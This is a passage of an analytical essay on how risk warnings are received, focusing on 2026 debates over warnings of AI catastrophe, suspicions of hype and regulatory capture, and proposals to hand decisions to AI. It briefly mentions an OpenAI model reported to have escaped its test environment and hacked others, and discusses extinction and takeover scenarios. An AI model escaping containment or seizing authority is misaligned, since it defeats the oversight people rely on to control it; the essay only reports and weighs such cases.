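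Feinberg and Willer argue that a catastrophe that strikes innocent people, including children, contradicts the belief in a just world, and that some people protect the belief by doubting the catastrophe. In their second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences, some of which were about justice prevailing, and then watched an alarming video about the climate. Those given the sentences about justice were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

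Both experiments were small, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce many effects of subtle prompts like the scrambled sentences. The two endings in the first experiment also differed in more than whether they offered a solution, since only one dwelt on horrors. An article that described the same horrors and then the technology would have been a better test of whether a remedy makes bad news easier to believe.

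A far larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024), had more complicated results. It tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of them presented frightening facts about the effects of climate change. The study measured whether people believed in climate change, supported policies against it, would share information about it on social media, and would do some tedious work to have trees planted.

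The frightening facts increased information sharing by about 12%, more than any other intervention. Effects on belief and policy support were much smaller. Making climate change seem closer to home raised belief the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. None of the eleven interventions got people to do more of the tedious work, and several led them to do less, perhaps partly because the interventions had already taken up their time.

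Whether a gloomy message "works" therefore depends on what its author wants from the audience. Fear got people to share the message, which takes one click, but it didn't increase tree planting. Hope did no better at getting people to plant trees. Another of the eleven interventions gave examples of people solving large problems by acting together, which comes close to an efficacy message. It didn't increase tree planting either.

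### Remedies that create doubt

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy proposed for it. Campbell and Kay (2014) named it in *Solution Aversion*. In one of their experiments, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed policy. Some participants read about government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, while others read about a free-market approach, such as innovation in green technology.

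Given the same forecast, only 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers, but most Democrats would not have found either one very objectionable. When Campbell and Kay turned to violent burglaries, people who favoured strict gun control were the ones who played down the problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

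Campbell and Kay see this as motivated disbelief, in which people reject a problem to avoid its solution. People might also be partly judging the speaker's motives. A Republican who suspects that some scientists exaggerate warming because they want more regulation will trust a forecast less when it arrives with a proposal for a tax. This hidden-agenda reading isn't absurd, though it would take a great deal of suspicion to explain a drop from 55% to 22%. A study could separate the two explanations by having one person give the forecast and an unconnected person propose the remedy. That should reduce suspicion of the forecaster without changing how much people dislike the remedy.

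A speaker who offers a solution when pressed for one may only be misread in a different way. An engineer who warns that a flood wall will fail sounds like a complainer if she stops there, but if she recommends a new wall, the council may suspect her of seeking work for her firm, which builds them. When an audience insists on hearing a remedy immediately, people may also judge whether the risk is real by whether they like the first remedy they hear.

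### "If you have no solution, don't raise the problem"

The rule that people should raise a risk only when they can offer a solution has some merit, because attention is scarce and can be better spent on risks that someone knows how to reduce. Suppose a town council has one free hour before it votes on the budget. A flood has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade and would do $100 million of damage, but a wall costing $2 million would cut the chance to 2%. An earthquake also has a 10% chance and would do $300 million of damage, but nobody knows how to reduce it.

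The wall would prevent an expected $8 million of damage, or $6 million after paying for it. If an hour spent on the earthquake had a 5% chance of turning up some way to halve the damage, the hour would be worth

0.05 × 0.5 × 10% × $300 million = $750,000

The council should spend its hour on the flood, although the earthquake is the more serious threat. It should also find a second hour for the earthquake, because that hour would be worth $750,000, more than most council meetings are worth.

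Despair also does harm. Someone who learns of a danger they can't escape, reduce or prepare for may lose sleep over it and gain nothing. A parent has good reason not to describe an incurable epidemic to a six-year-old at bedtime. The rule may also discourage people who raise problems mainly because they enjoy it, and make others think a little longer before they speak.

These are all reasons to choose the time and the audience carefully, but none of them is evidence about how likely the danger is. The town's earthquake risk stays the same if the council drops the subject from its agenda. Yet people easily go from thinking "nobody knows what to do about this" to thinking "it can't be as bad as all that", and the experiments on solution aversion suggest that disliking a remedy can also lead people to doubt the danger.

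The lack of a remedy should make a listener more doubtful only if people who describe real dangers offer remedies more often than people who describe imaginary ones. They may do so slightly more often, since a person who has studied a problem for years usually has some idea of what might help, and having none may be a sign of shallow work. But people who invent dangers for profit, such as quacks who make up diseases, nearly always offer a remedy, because they are selling it. Since the two tendencies offset each other, the lack of a remedy is probably very weak evidence in most cases and should hardly change the listener's opinion of the risk.

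The rule also assumes that whoever finds a problem should solve it. In June 1981 the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency, reported that five young men in Los Angeles had developed a rare kind of pneumonia. The doctors who described these cases, later recognised as AIDS, didn't know the cause and had no cure. Their report let other doctors recognise the disease and researchers look for the virus. Blood banks in the United States began testing donations for the virus in 1985, two years before regulators there approved the first drug against it. If the doctors had waited until they had a treatment to recommend, many more people would have caught the disease.

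A listener can ask for a solution without meaning any of this. Asking "What should we do?" is often a sign that the warning has convinced them. The question becomes a bad argument when the listener treats "I don't know" as a reason to stop worrying.

### The risks that nobody mentions

An organisation that insists on solutions will hear mostly about problems that have them. Suppose a hospital faces 100 serious risks, and its staff know of a remedy for 30. They report 90% of those 30 but, because the director dislikes complaints, only 20% of the other 70. She then hears about 27 risks with a known remedy and 14 without. About two-thirds of the risks reported to her have a remedy, compared with 30% of all the hospital's risks, so she may well conclude that insisting on solutions works. Of the 59 risks she never hears about, 56 have no known remedy, and these most need someone with a budget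 to start looking for one.

The numbers are invented, but research on speaking up at work suggests how such a filter could develop. According to Nieberle and Fladerer, managers are more likely to back ideas that are important and take little effort to carry out. Employees notice which ideas managers listen to, and Newton cites studies in which people who thought speaking up was futile raised fewer problems and made fewer suggestions. The reluctance to deliver bad news would reduce the number of warnings further.

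Being approachable may not be enough for a director to correct this. In the research Newton reviews, employees made more suggestions when their boss was open-minded and they felt safe taking risks, but both conditions seemed to matter less for whether they raised problems.

Asking for solutions can also distort the warnings that people do raise. A nurse who expects a shortage of beds but has no solution may suggest shorter visiting hours, just to get her forecast onto the agenda of a director who wants solutions. The people at the meeting then spend twenty minutes on visiting hours, reject the idea because it would upset families, and move on to the next item without discussing the shortage.

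## How warnings and forecasts about AI are read

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe, and they recommend laws to prevent it. Some listeners doubt that the companies' staff are really worried. Others believe the worry is sincere but suspect that the warnings or the proposed laws would also make the companies money.

### A resignation before a share sale

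On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

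Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his reply, in which he personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low, but wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence do what its developers intend. The post drew more than 10 million views, according to a BBC figure in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

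Hubinger mostly gave a forecast, while Coxon also made recommendations. Coxon thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, and he urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions. Some of these distinctions disappeared as the story spread. A "Key Facts" box in The Korea Times attributed the 10% estimate to Anthropic, although the article below it correctly attributed it to Hubinger himself. Anyone who read only the box would have thought a company preparing to sell shares had announced a one-in-ten chance that its technology would kill everybody, and might well have wondered what the company hoped to gain.

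The computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the posts shocked her. She also thought some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were both approaching public listings. She did not suggest that Coxon or Hubinger wanted humanity to die out. This fits Stavrova's finding that people rarely assume a forecaster wants an outcome that everyone dreads.

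### Hype, distraction and capture

People who suspect a hidden agenda behind these warnings differ on what it is. In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguished three versions of the suspicion.

Some readers take warnings about AI as product hype. They reason that a system powerful enough to kill everyone is presumably powerful enough to do useful work for customers, so a warning about the danger also advertises the product.

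The second is distraction. A newspaper that gives a page to the risk of human extinction has less room to cover plagiarism, water use and other harms that AI companies are causing now.

The third is regulatory capture. Economists generally use the term for a regulator that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. In disputes over AI, it usually means that large companies use fear to get rules their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

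Evidence against one of these suspicions can support another. A company that asks the government to restrict its own products is probably not just trying to sell more of them, but a company seeking regulatory capture would make the same request.

An essay in the British magazine Prospect gives a version of the hype argument that doesn't require anyone to lie. The essay argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations most people can't understand, so successfully that the companies now seem to believe it. On this view, the industry's optimists and pessimists have more in common than it appears, because both proclaim how powerful AI is.

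The linguist Emily Bender complains in the same essay about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks journalists treat people in the industry as authorities, and either ignore critics or bring them on as the designated sceptics. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* answered "Wow. Oh my god." when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on the programme that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

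Bender is right that training AI models doesn't make someone an expert on everything that affects the risk of extinction. For example, whether governments would notice the danger in time is a political question. But this is a reason to consult more kinds of experts, who might put the risk higher or lower. The same limit on expertise applies to an engineer who says AI is safe.

The essay is less convincing about the technology. It says that AI's real successes in recent years come from models that do one thing well, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic's unreleased general-purpose Claude models had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power,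 but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

The newsletter Big Technology objects instead that estimates such as Hubinger's are guesswork, and that a percentage makes them look like mathematics. There are no past cases from which to calculate this risk. Still, readers learn more from "more than 10%" than from "could", which people also use for a chance of one in a million. If the risk really can't be quantified, there is also no basis for calling it negligible.

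### Alexander's three replies

Alexander thinks all three suspicions are clearly false. He first points to experts who don't work for AI companies and are just as worried as those who do. He cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, and says over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. The share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on how the question was worded, but even 38% is a large share of a group made up mostly of academics, who have no AI company to promote.

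He also points to people who gave up money or position. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Big Technology replies that speaking out can bring whistleblowers podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

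Many people believe AI is dangerous without sharing AI companies' financial interests, so those interests can't be the main reason people believe it. The companies may still exploit the belief, just as a firm that sells burglar alarms may exaggerate the local crime rate even if the police are worried about crime too.

Alexander also argues that the leaders of AI companies were worried about AI before they had companies. In 2013, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence, though he didn't work in technology then. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He also called on governments to regulate it.

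So these men did not invent the fear to sell a product. But sincere people can still prefer the remedies that suit them, and these men now know much better than in 2015 which rules would help or hurt their companies. Their early statements are also weak evidence that the danger is real, because people who already thought AI would be enormously powerful were more likely to start AI companies than people who expected little to come of it.

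His last argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Big Technology gives reasons to think so. Politicians seized on the warnings from Anthropic's researchers to call for hearings and for pauses on building data centres, at a time when AI companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations. The previous month an investor, Gavin Baker, had complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI. He feared this was making business difficult for AI companies, according to the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

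Anthropic's share listing in November broke records, so the warnings didn't ruin it. Nobody knows whether they raised or lowered the price, because there is no way to observe the same listing without them. This last argument also works better against the charge of hype than against the charge of regulatory capture. A company might accept bad publicity, and even slower growth, if the resulting law kept its competitors out.

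### What a motive does to the evidence

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and then hears a company warn that it is. If the listener trusts the company, she might think it would give such a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her estimate should then rise to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

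Now suppose she decides that the company warns people only because it is good for business, and would do so 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real. Because the warning is equally likely either way, her estimate stays at 10%. A motive that fully explains the warning makes it worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than she thought before she heard it. Listeners are therefore wrong to conclude that there is no danger just because the company profits from the warning. She can still learn from people without the motive, so Alexander's academics matter more to this question than Amodei's sincerity.

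Several critics of Anthropic accept that its warnings are sincere. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote of Amodei that "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying", but also that his commercial ambitions clearly came first, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from years of covering technology companies that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their concern. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety who accepts that the staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical. Shapira argues that Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI by presenting safety as a solvable problem.

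### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Unlike the other two suspicions, the charge of distraction doesn't depend on anybody's motives, because even an honest warning could draw attention away from lost jobs or stolen work. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes in the Prospect essay that regulations built around "a future fantasy" would make people "lose sight of where the real power lies".

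Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

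The experiment is good evidence that people can worry about AI's present harms and its future risks at once, at least while answering a survey. But Stilgoe's concern is mainly about regulators, whose time is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on copyright. An experiment on individual readers can't detect that kind of competition. Researchers would have to compare how much time legislators gave to present harms before and after a wave of warnings.

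Events in 2026 hint that concern about extinction and concern about AI's present harms can reinforce each other. Data centres are one of the present harms that critics accuse the industry of ignoring, and warnings about extinction gave politicians another reason to call for pauses on building them. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in the year in which 77% of Americans were worried that AI data centres would raise the cost of electricity. We can't know whether the figure would have been higher if nobody had mentioned extinction, but talk of extinction had clearly not stopped people from worrying about data centres.

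### The proposals as evidence

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slowing AI development. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to coordinate with China. Altman agreed within hours.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he argued that the two companies could do so whenever they liked because nobody else was close to them. If they refused to slow down without new regulation, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

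A company that warns about AI while racing to build it could still be honestly afraid. Suppose Anthropic believes that the chance of disaster is 10% if it and OpenAI both race, 9% if it slows down alone and 4% if both slow down. By slowing down alone, it would give up its lead to reduce the risk by one percentage point. A law that made both companies slow down would reduce the risk by six points and leave their relative positions unchanged. Both an honest company and a cynical one could therefore keep racing while asking for the law, so racing is weak evidence of a company's motives.

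A company that slows down on its own gives better evidence of honest concern, because a cynical company has less reason to do so. At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Sacks might not be persuaded. He had already argued that caution was good business, because a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to lawsuits and customers want reliable products. But if people read a slowdown as only good business sense and a refusal to slow down as a bid for regulatory capture, nothing the companies do could count as evidence of honest concern.

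On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. VandeHei and Allen describe one such limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. The law would let the government block training or releases. Amodei still opposed stopping AI development altogether, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable.

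Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell only one family of models, but that they would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves. If complying with the law cost $30 million a year, a company with $60 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $15 million in revenue would have to spend twice its revenue.

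If the law exempted companies with revenue of $500 million or less, the start-up would pay nothing, but a company that had just crossed that threshold would pay 6% of its revenue. Amodei had said in August that many of the rules Anthropic favoured exempted small companies or covered only the most advanced models. Whether such a law protects Anthropic from competition therefore depends on where Congress sets the threshold, and particularly on how it treats medium-sized companies that might soon become rivals.

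Two other parts of the plan are hard to reconcile with capture, since a company that wanted the law to protect it would probably have asked for the opposite. In September Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process to replace product liability, so that nobody could sue a company that had followed the rules. Amodei now wrote that complying with the law should not protect companies from being sued. He also thought federal rules should mostly be a minimum, with states free to set stricter ones in most areas. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

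Responding to the September essay, Karpf complained that Amodei wants the government to make everyone adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has, which would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more. He also doubted that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would remain independent. He thought that if they earned a fifth of what the people around them did, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

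Mowshowitz, who is much more worried about AI than Sacks is, thinks the proposals may be too weak. He suspects companies could easily game the risk reports, and says evaluators have not received all the access they were promised. He and Sacks may both be right, because a rule that is easy for the company that designed it can still be expensive for everybody else.

Sacks has made two accusations. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which is a claim about what Anthropic's leaders intend. In March 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he allowed that their motives might be ideological but said the result would still be capture, because new companies could not overcome the regulatory barriers. The second accusation is easier to defend and to test, because it doesn't require knowing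 what Anthropic's leaders privately want. People could check it by counting how many new companies enter the market after such a law passes.

Neither accusation bears on how dangerous AI is. A badly designed law against a real danger can still enrich the companies that wrote it. Solution aversion may make this easy to forget, since anyone who dislikes regulation has a reason to hope the danger is imaginary. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so his opponents could also ask who benefits from his position, but the answer wouldn't show whether superintelligence is safe.

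### Futures that some people would like

Some people would like machines to do most of the work, so it is harder to be sure that a listener is wrong to take a forecast of such a world as approval.

Robin Hanson, the economist who helped design the Policy Analysis Market, wrote a book-length forecast of this kind, *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulation, a working copy of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer. Hanson assumed that engineers would be able to make ems before they could build equally capable AI any other way, and used standard economics to work out what would follow. Since anyone could copy a productive em cheaply, competition would push wages down to roughly what it costs to run one. Ems would soon far outnumber people. Ordinary humans, unable to compete for jobs, would live on investments they had made beforehand.

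Hanson presented this as a forecast, not a proposal. He thought that before people can decide what to change, they need to know what will happen if nobody intervenes. The economist Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, criticised the book's language. Writing that humans have "retired" gives a different impression from writing that nobody will ever employ them again, although both could describe the same people living on the same savings.

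Hanson's own preferences also complicate the claim of neutrality. Towards the end of the book he evaluates the world he has described and finds much to like, so readers who conclude that he is fairly comfortable with this future are reading him correctly. Ems would rarely go hungry or fall ill, and there would be so many of them that their world could look like a great improvement to anyone who judges a society by its total wellbeing.

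That conclusion doesn't show whether the forecast is right. The argument about wages depends on how cheaply ems could be copied, and someone horrified by the result could follow the same steps. Hanson's wishes are more likely to have affected his judgement where the evidence was thin, as it was on whether ems would arrive before other very capable AI. Companies have now built such AI by training models on data, and no one has yet emulated a human brain.

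*AI 2027* has a slightly different problem because its scenario has two endings. In one, the leading companies keep racing and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the leading American company slows down enough to make its AI safe, and humanity survives, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power. Few readers would suppose that the writers hoped for the first ending, but it would be natural to take the second as their plan, since it is the better of the two futures they describe.

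*AI 2027* warns readers that it does not endorse many of the decisions in its slowdown ending. That ending tries to describe how things might plausibly turn out well after a dangerous start, not what people should do. A sensible reader could take it as a recommendation, so this disclaimer is more useful than the stated hope that the disaster won't happen. However, readers who want to know what to do about the scenario have to look elsewhere.

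### "Will", "should" and the handover

In late November 2026, Amodei was accused of wanting a future in which AI makes decisions for people. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources combined a forecast ("will") with approval ("should").

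Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told her that expecting a handover was extremely common among people concerned with AI safety, but that "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Ball is right to distinguish expecting a handover from approving of one, although his employer competes with Anthropic and Altman had been publicly defending human control that same month.

Mills also collected several of Amodei's own remarks, which are of quite different kinds.

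| Amodei's remark | What he was doing |
|---|---|
| AI systems will lead scientific research and give humans orders (November 2024) | Predicting |
| A future economy might let AI systems decide how to distribute resources (2024) | Describing a possibility |
| Democracies may need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first (February 2026) | Recommending, under a condition |
| In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people will want to turn decisions over to AI (February 2026) | Approving |

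Amodei does favour giving AI some important decisions, so people had not simply misunderstood a forecast. The usual example is that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, the argument goes, it makes sense for people to drive much less. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The report's headline, about "surrendering human free will", made no distinction between letting AI drive a car and letting it run a country.

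Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes, he compared government by AI to autocracy and said it would be wrong even if AI made better decisions. He complained that people often confuse AI running the world with AI doing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also argued that if he thought handing government over to AI was a good idea, he would say so, since he had never been afraid to defend unpopular views.

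That last argument has some weight, but not much. An executive who tells the public that AI might kill them is clearly willing to be unpopular, but almost any executive would hesitate to announce that machines should replace elected governments. His essays are better evidence, because several of them called for democratic control of AI before anyone accused him of opposing it.

Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. The two sides barely contradict each other, however. Mills accurately reported that Amodei wants AI to make some life-and-death decisions, and he denied wanting it to govern. Her claim about a consensus among some employees could also be true whatever Amodei believes.

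Her report also cites an old Anthropic presentation slide that came out in a lawsuit and is harder to interpret. The slide described the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The word "utopia" sounds like approval, but a single slide doesn't show whether its author was serious or how many colleagues agreed.

Amodei in turn accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talked about human control while building much the same products as Anthropic. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, had repeated his old prediction that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors". He has supported technology that would connect brains to computers so that people can keep up with AI, which suggests that he doesn't want the outcome he predicts.

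### Warnings and violence

After an attack on Altman's home in April 2026, critics of AI warnings argued that apocalyptic language encourages violence. They reasoned that someone who sincerely believes a few executives are about to kill his family may decide that attacking them is self-defence.

The claim that a warning can lead to violence is more plausible when the audience is large. If ten million people read a warning and it moves one in five million of them to violence, two people will attack somebody. But the same is true of any grave accusation that reaches enough people, such as a report that a company is poisoning a river or that a government is rigging elections. A rule against statements that might provoke one reader in five million would forbid a great deal of accurate journalism.

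People who warn about AI can also reply that violence makes no sense on their own account of the danger. Coxon described companies locked in a race because each believed the others would not act responsibly. If he is right, the other companies would keep racing after an attack on one executive, and the public would probably be less willing to listen to anyone who wanted to stop the race. He ended his thread by urging researchers to use their position to demand change, and he was optimistic that companies could coordinate.

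Altman's history makes it difficult to blame the attack on the critics of AI companies alone, since a ban on apocalyptic language would also have applied to his own 2015 warning. But some critics went further and accused particular people of bringing the catastrophe about. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" is an accusation of this kind, unlike Hubinger's 10% figure. Such accusations give an angry reader a target, but they may also be fair, since particular people do decide whether to build these systems.

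A much harder case is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in *Time* in March 2023. Yudkowsky predicted that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would be the death of everyone on Earth. He recommended an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre in an air strike, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training.

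This was not neutral analysis, and readers who said that Yudkowsky was calling for the use of force were correct. But he meant force by governments under an international agreement, and he later stressed that he did not mean attacks by private individuals. Most people accept the same distinction between wanting the police to raid illegal weapons factories and encouraging the neighbours to burn them down.

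The comparison with police raids does not cover the passage about nuclear war, since raids seldom put millions of lives at risk. Yudkowsky was weighing lives against lives, which makes this a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one, but many readers were probably appalled that he weighed them at all. Whether the trade makes sense depends on how likely the AI catastrophe is. Suppose that enforcing the ban would work, but would carry a 1% risk of a nuclear war that kills two billion people, or 20 million expected deaths. If unrestricted AI has a 50% chance of killing all eight billion people, the ban would prevent four billion expected deaths. If the chance is only 0.1%, the ban would prevent eight million, fewer than the 20 million expected from enforcing it.

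With these invented figures, the answer changes when the chance of extinction reaches 0.25%. Someone who thinks the real chance is far lower has good reason to find the proposal monstrous. But Yudkowsky thought it was far higher, and a critic who reads the article as evidence that he likes violence has mistaken a disagreement about probability for one about the value of human life.

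## What helps analysis of AI risk to be heard as analysis

A researcher who publicly forecasts an AI catastrophe can try to prevent misunderstanding by saying what she hopes for, disclosing what she stands to gain, keeping her recommendations separate from the forecast, stating the conditions behind it and acknowledging how listeners feel. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from experiments on lotteries, climate change or health. The available tests of messages about AI mainly measured whether people became more worried or readier to act, not what they thought the speaker wanted.

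### Saying what one hopes for

Listeners who wonder why someone is forecasting a disaster will supply their own reason if the speaker doesn't give one. A researcher can say that she hopes she is wrong and that she is giving her estimate because a parliamentary committee asked for it. The best evidence that this helps comes from the lottery experiments, where people disliked a bearer of bad news less if they knew she meant well. But some of those messengers stood to win money if the listener won, whereas listeners can't easily check what a researcher hopes for.

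A researcher's stated hope is probably most useful when people disagree about whether the outcome is good. Few listeners suppose that anyone wants human extinction, so denying that she wants it gains her little and may sound defensive. If she forecasts that machines will do most paid work, listeners have more reason to wonder whether she wants that. She may also have mixed feelings about that future, and if she admits that parts of it appeal to her, her opponents will quote the admission. Explaining why she is speaking has limits too, because many readers of the Castro essays knew that the writer had not chosen his side and still took the essay partly as his own opinion.

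### Interests and sacrifices

If a researcher discloses that they own shares in an AI company, listeners can take that into account, and nobody can later expose it as a secret. But listeners still have to judge how much weight to give it. Some may ignore the shares, while others may dismiss a careful forecast because of them.

Giving up the shares is more convincing, because an insincere person would be much less willing to do it. Suppose a listener thinks that half of the employees who warn about AI are sincere, and that 20% of the sincere ones would resign and give up their shares, compared with 2% of the others. When an employee does both, the probability that they are sincere rises from 50% to about 91%. Claiming to be sincere would leave it at 50%, because everybody would claim it. Coxon's resignation is evidence of this kind, but it supports his sincerity much more than his forecast,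 since sincere people can be wrong. Resigning also means that the company loses a worried employee and the public loses a forecaster with inside knowledge.

That argument rests on invented numbers, and the closest experiment varied the messenger's profession, not their financial interests. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI was good for the environment, that it was bad for it, or nothing at all. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from -100 to 100. The negative text lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet, and the messenger made little difference to other answers. But neither messenger had an obvious financial stake, and electricity use is a much less alarming subject than extinction.

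Listeners may care more about the messenger when a warning comes from someone who runs an AI company. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants then found catastrophe much more plausible.

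Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the versions at random, so the new story may not explain all of the improvement. Still, an account of an actual incident plausibly depends less on trust in the speaker than an executive's opinion does. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei blamed the public's negative view of AI on "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. If he is right, executives can't achieve much by disclosing their interests more fully.

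### Keeping the forecast apart from the recommendation

Roger Pielke, who criticised the taboo on climate adaptation, described the roles experts can play in politics in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He imagined a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. An "issue advocate" tells the visitor to go to one restaurant, while an "honest broker" hands over a guide to all the restaurants in town so the visitor can choose by taste and budget. Pielke was particularly critical of experts who push one option while claiming only to report the science.

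An honest broker on AI would estimate how a pause, a licensing system, stricter liability and no new rules would each affect the risk. This gives people who ask "What should we do?" a more useful answer than a forecast alone, but leaves the choice to them. It also takes much more work, and the broker can still favour one option by leaving out its strongest rivals.

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether open advocacy damages a scientist's credibility. They had more than 1,200 American adults read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes six versions of the post, ranging from a plain finding about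 carbon dioxide levels to calls for specific policies, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants. Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly. The researchers, who published the study in 2017, suggested that what a scientist advocates may matter more than whether the scientist advocates anything.

A Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, and the experiment did not cover newspaper articles, rallies or civil disobedience. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the result but warned that scientists should not take it as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). Many participants probably already assumed that a climate scientist would want lower emissions, so they learned little about Wilson from his post. They rated his credibility, but people can trust an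 expert's facts while knowing which policy the expert wants. Applying the result to AI therefore takes some guesswork, especially when the expert works for a company that the policy would affect. Open support for a political party is probably riskier than support for a policy.

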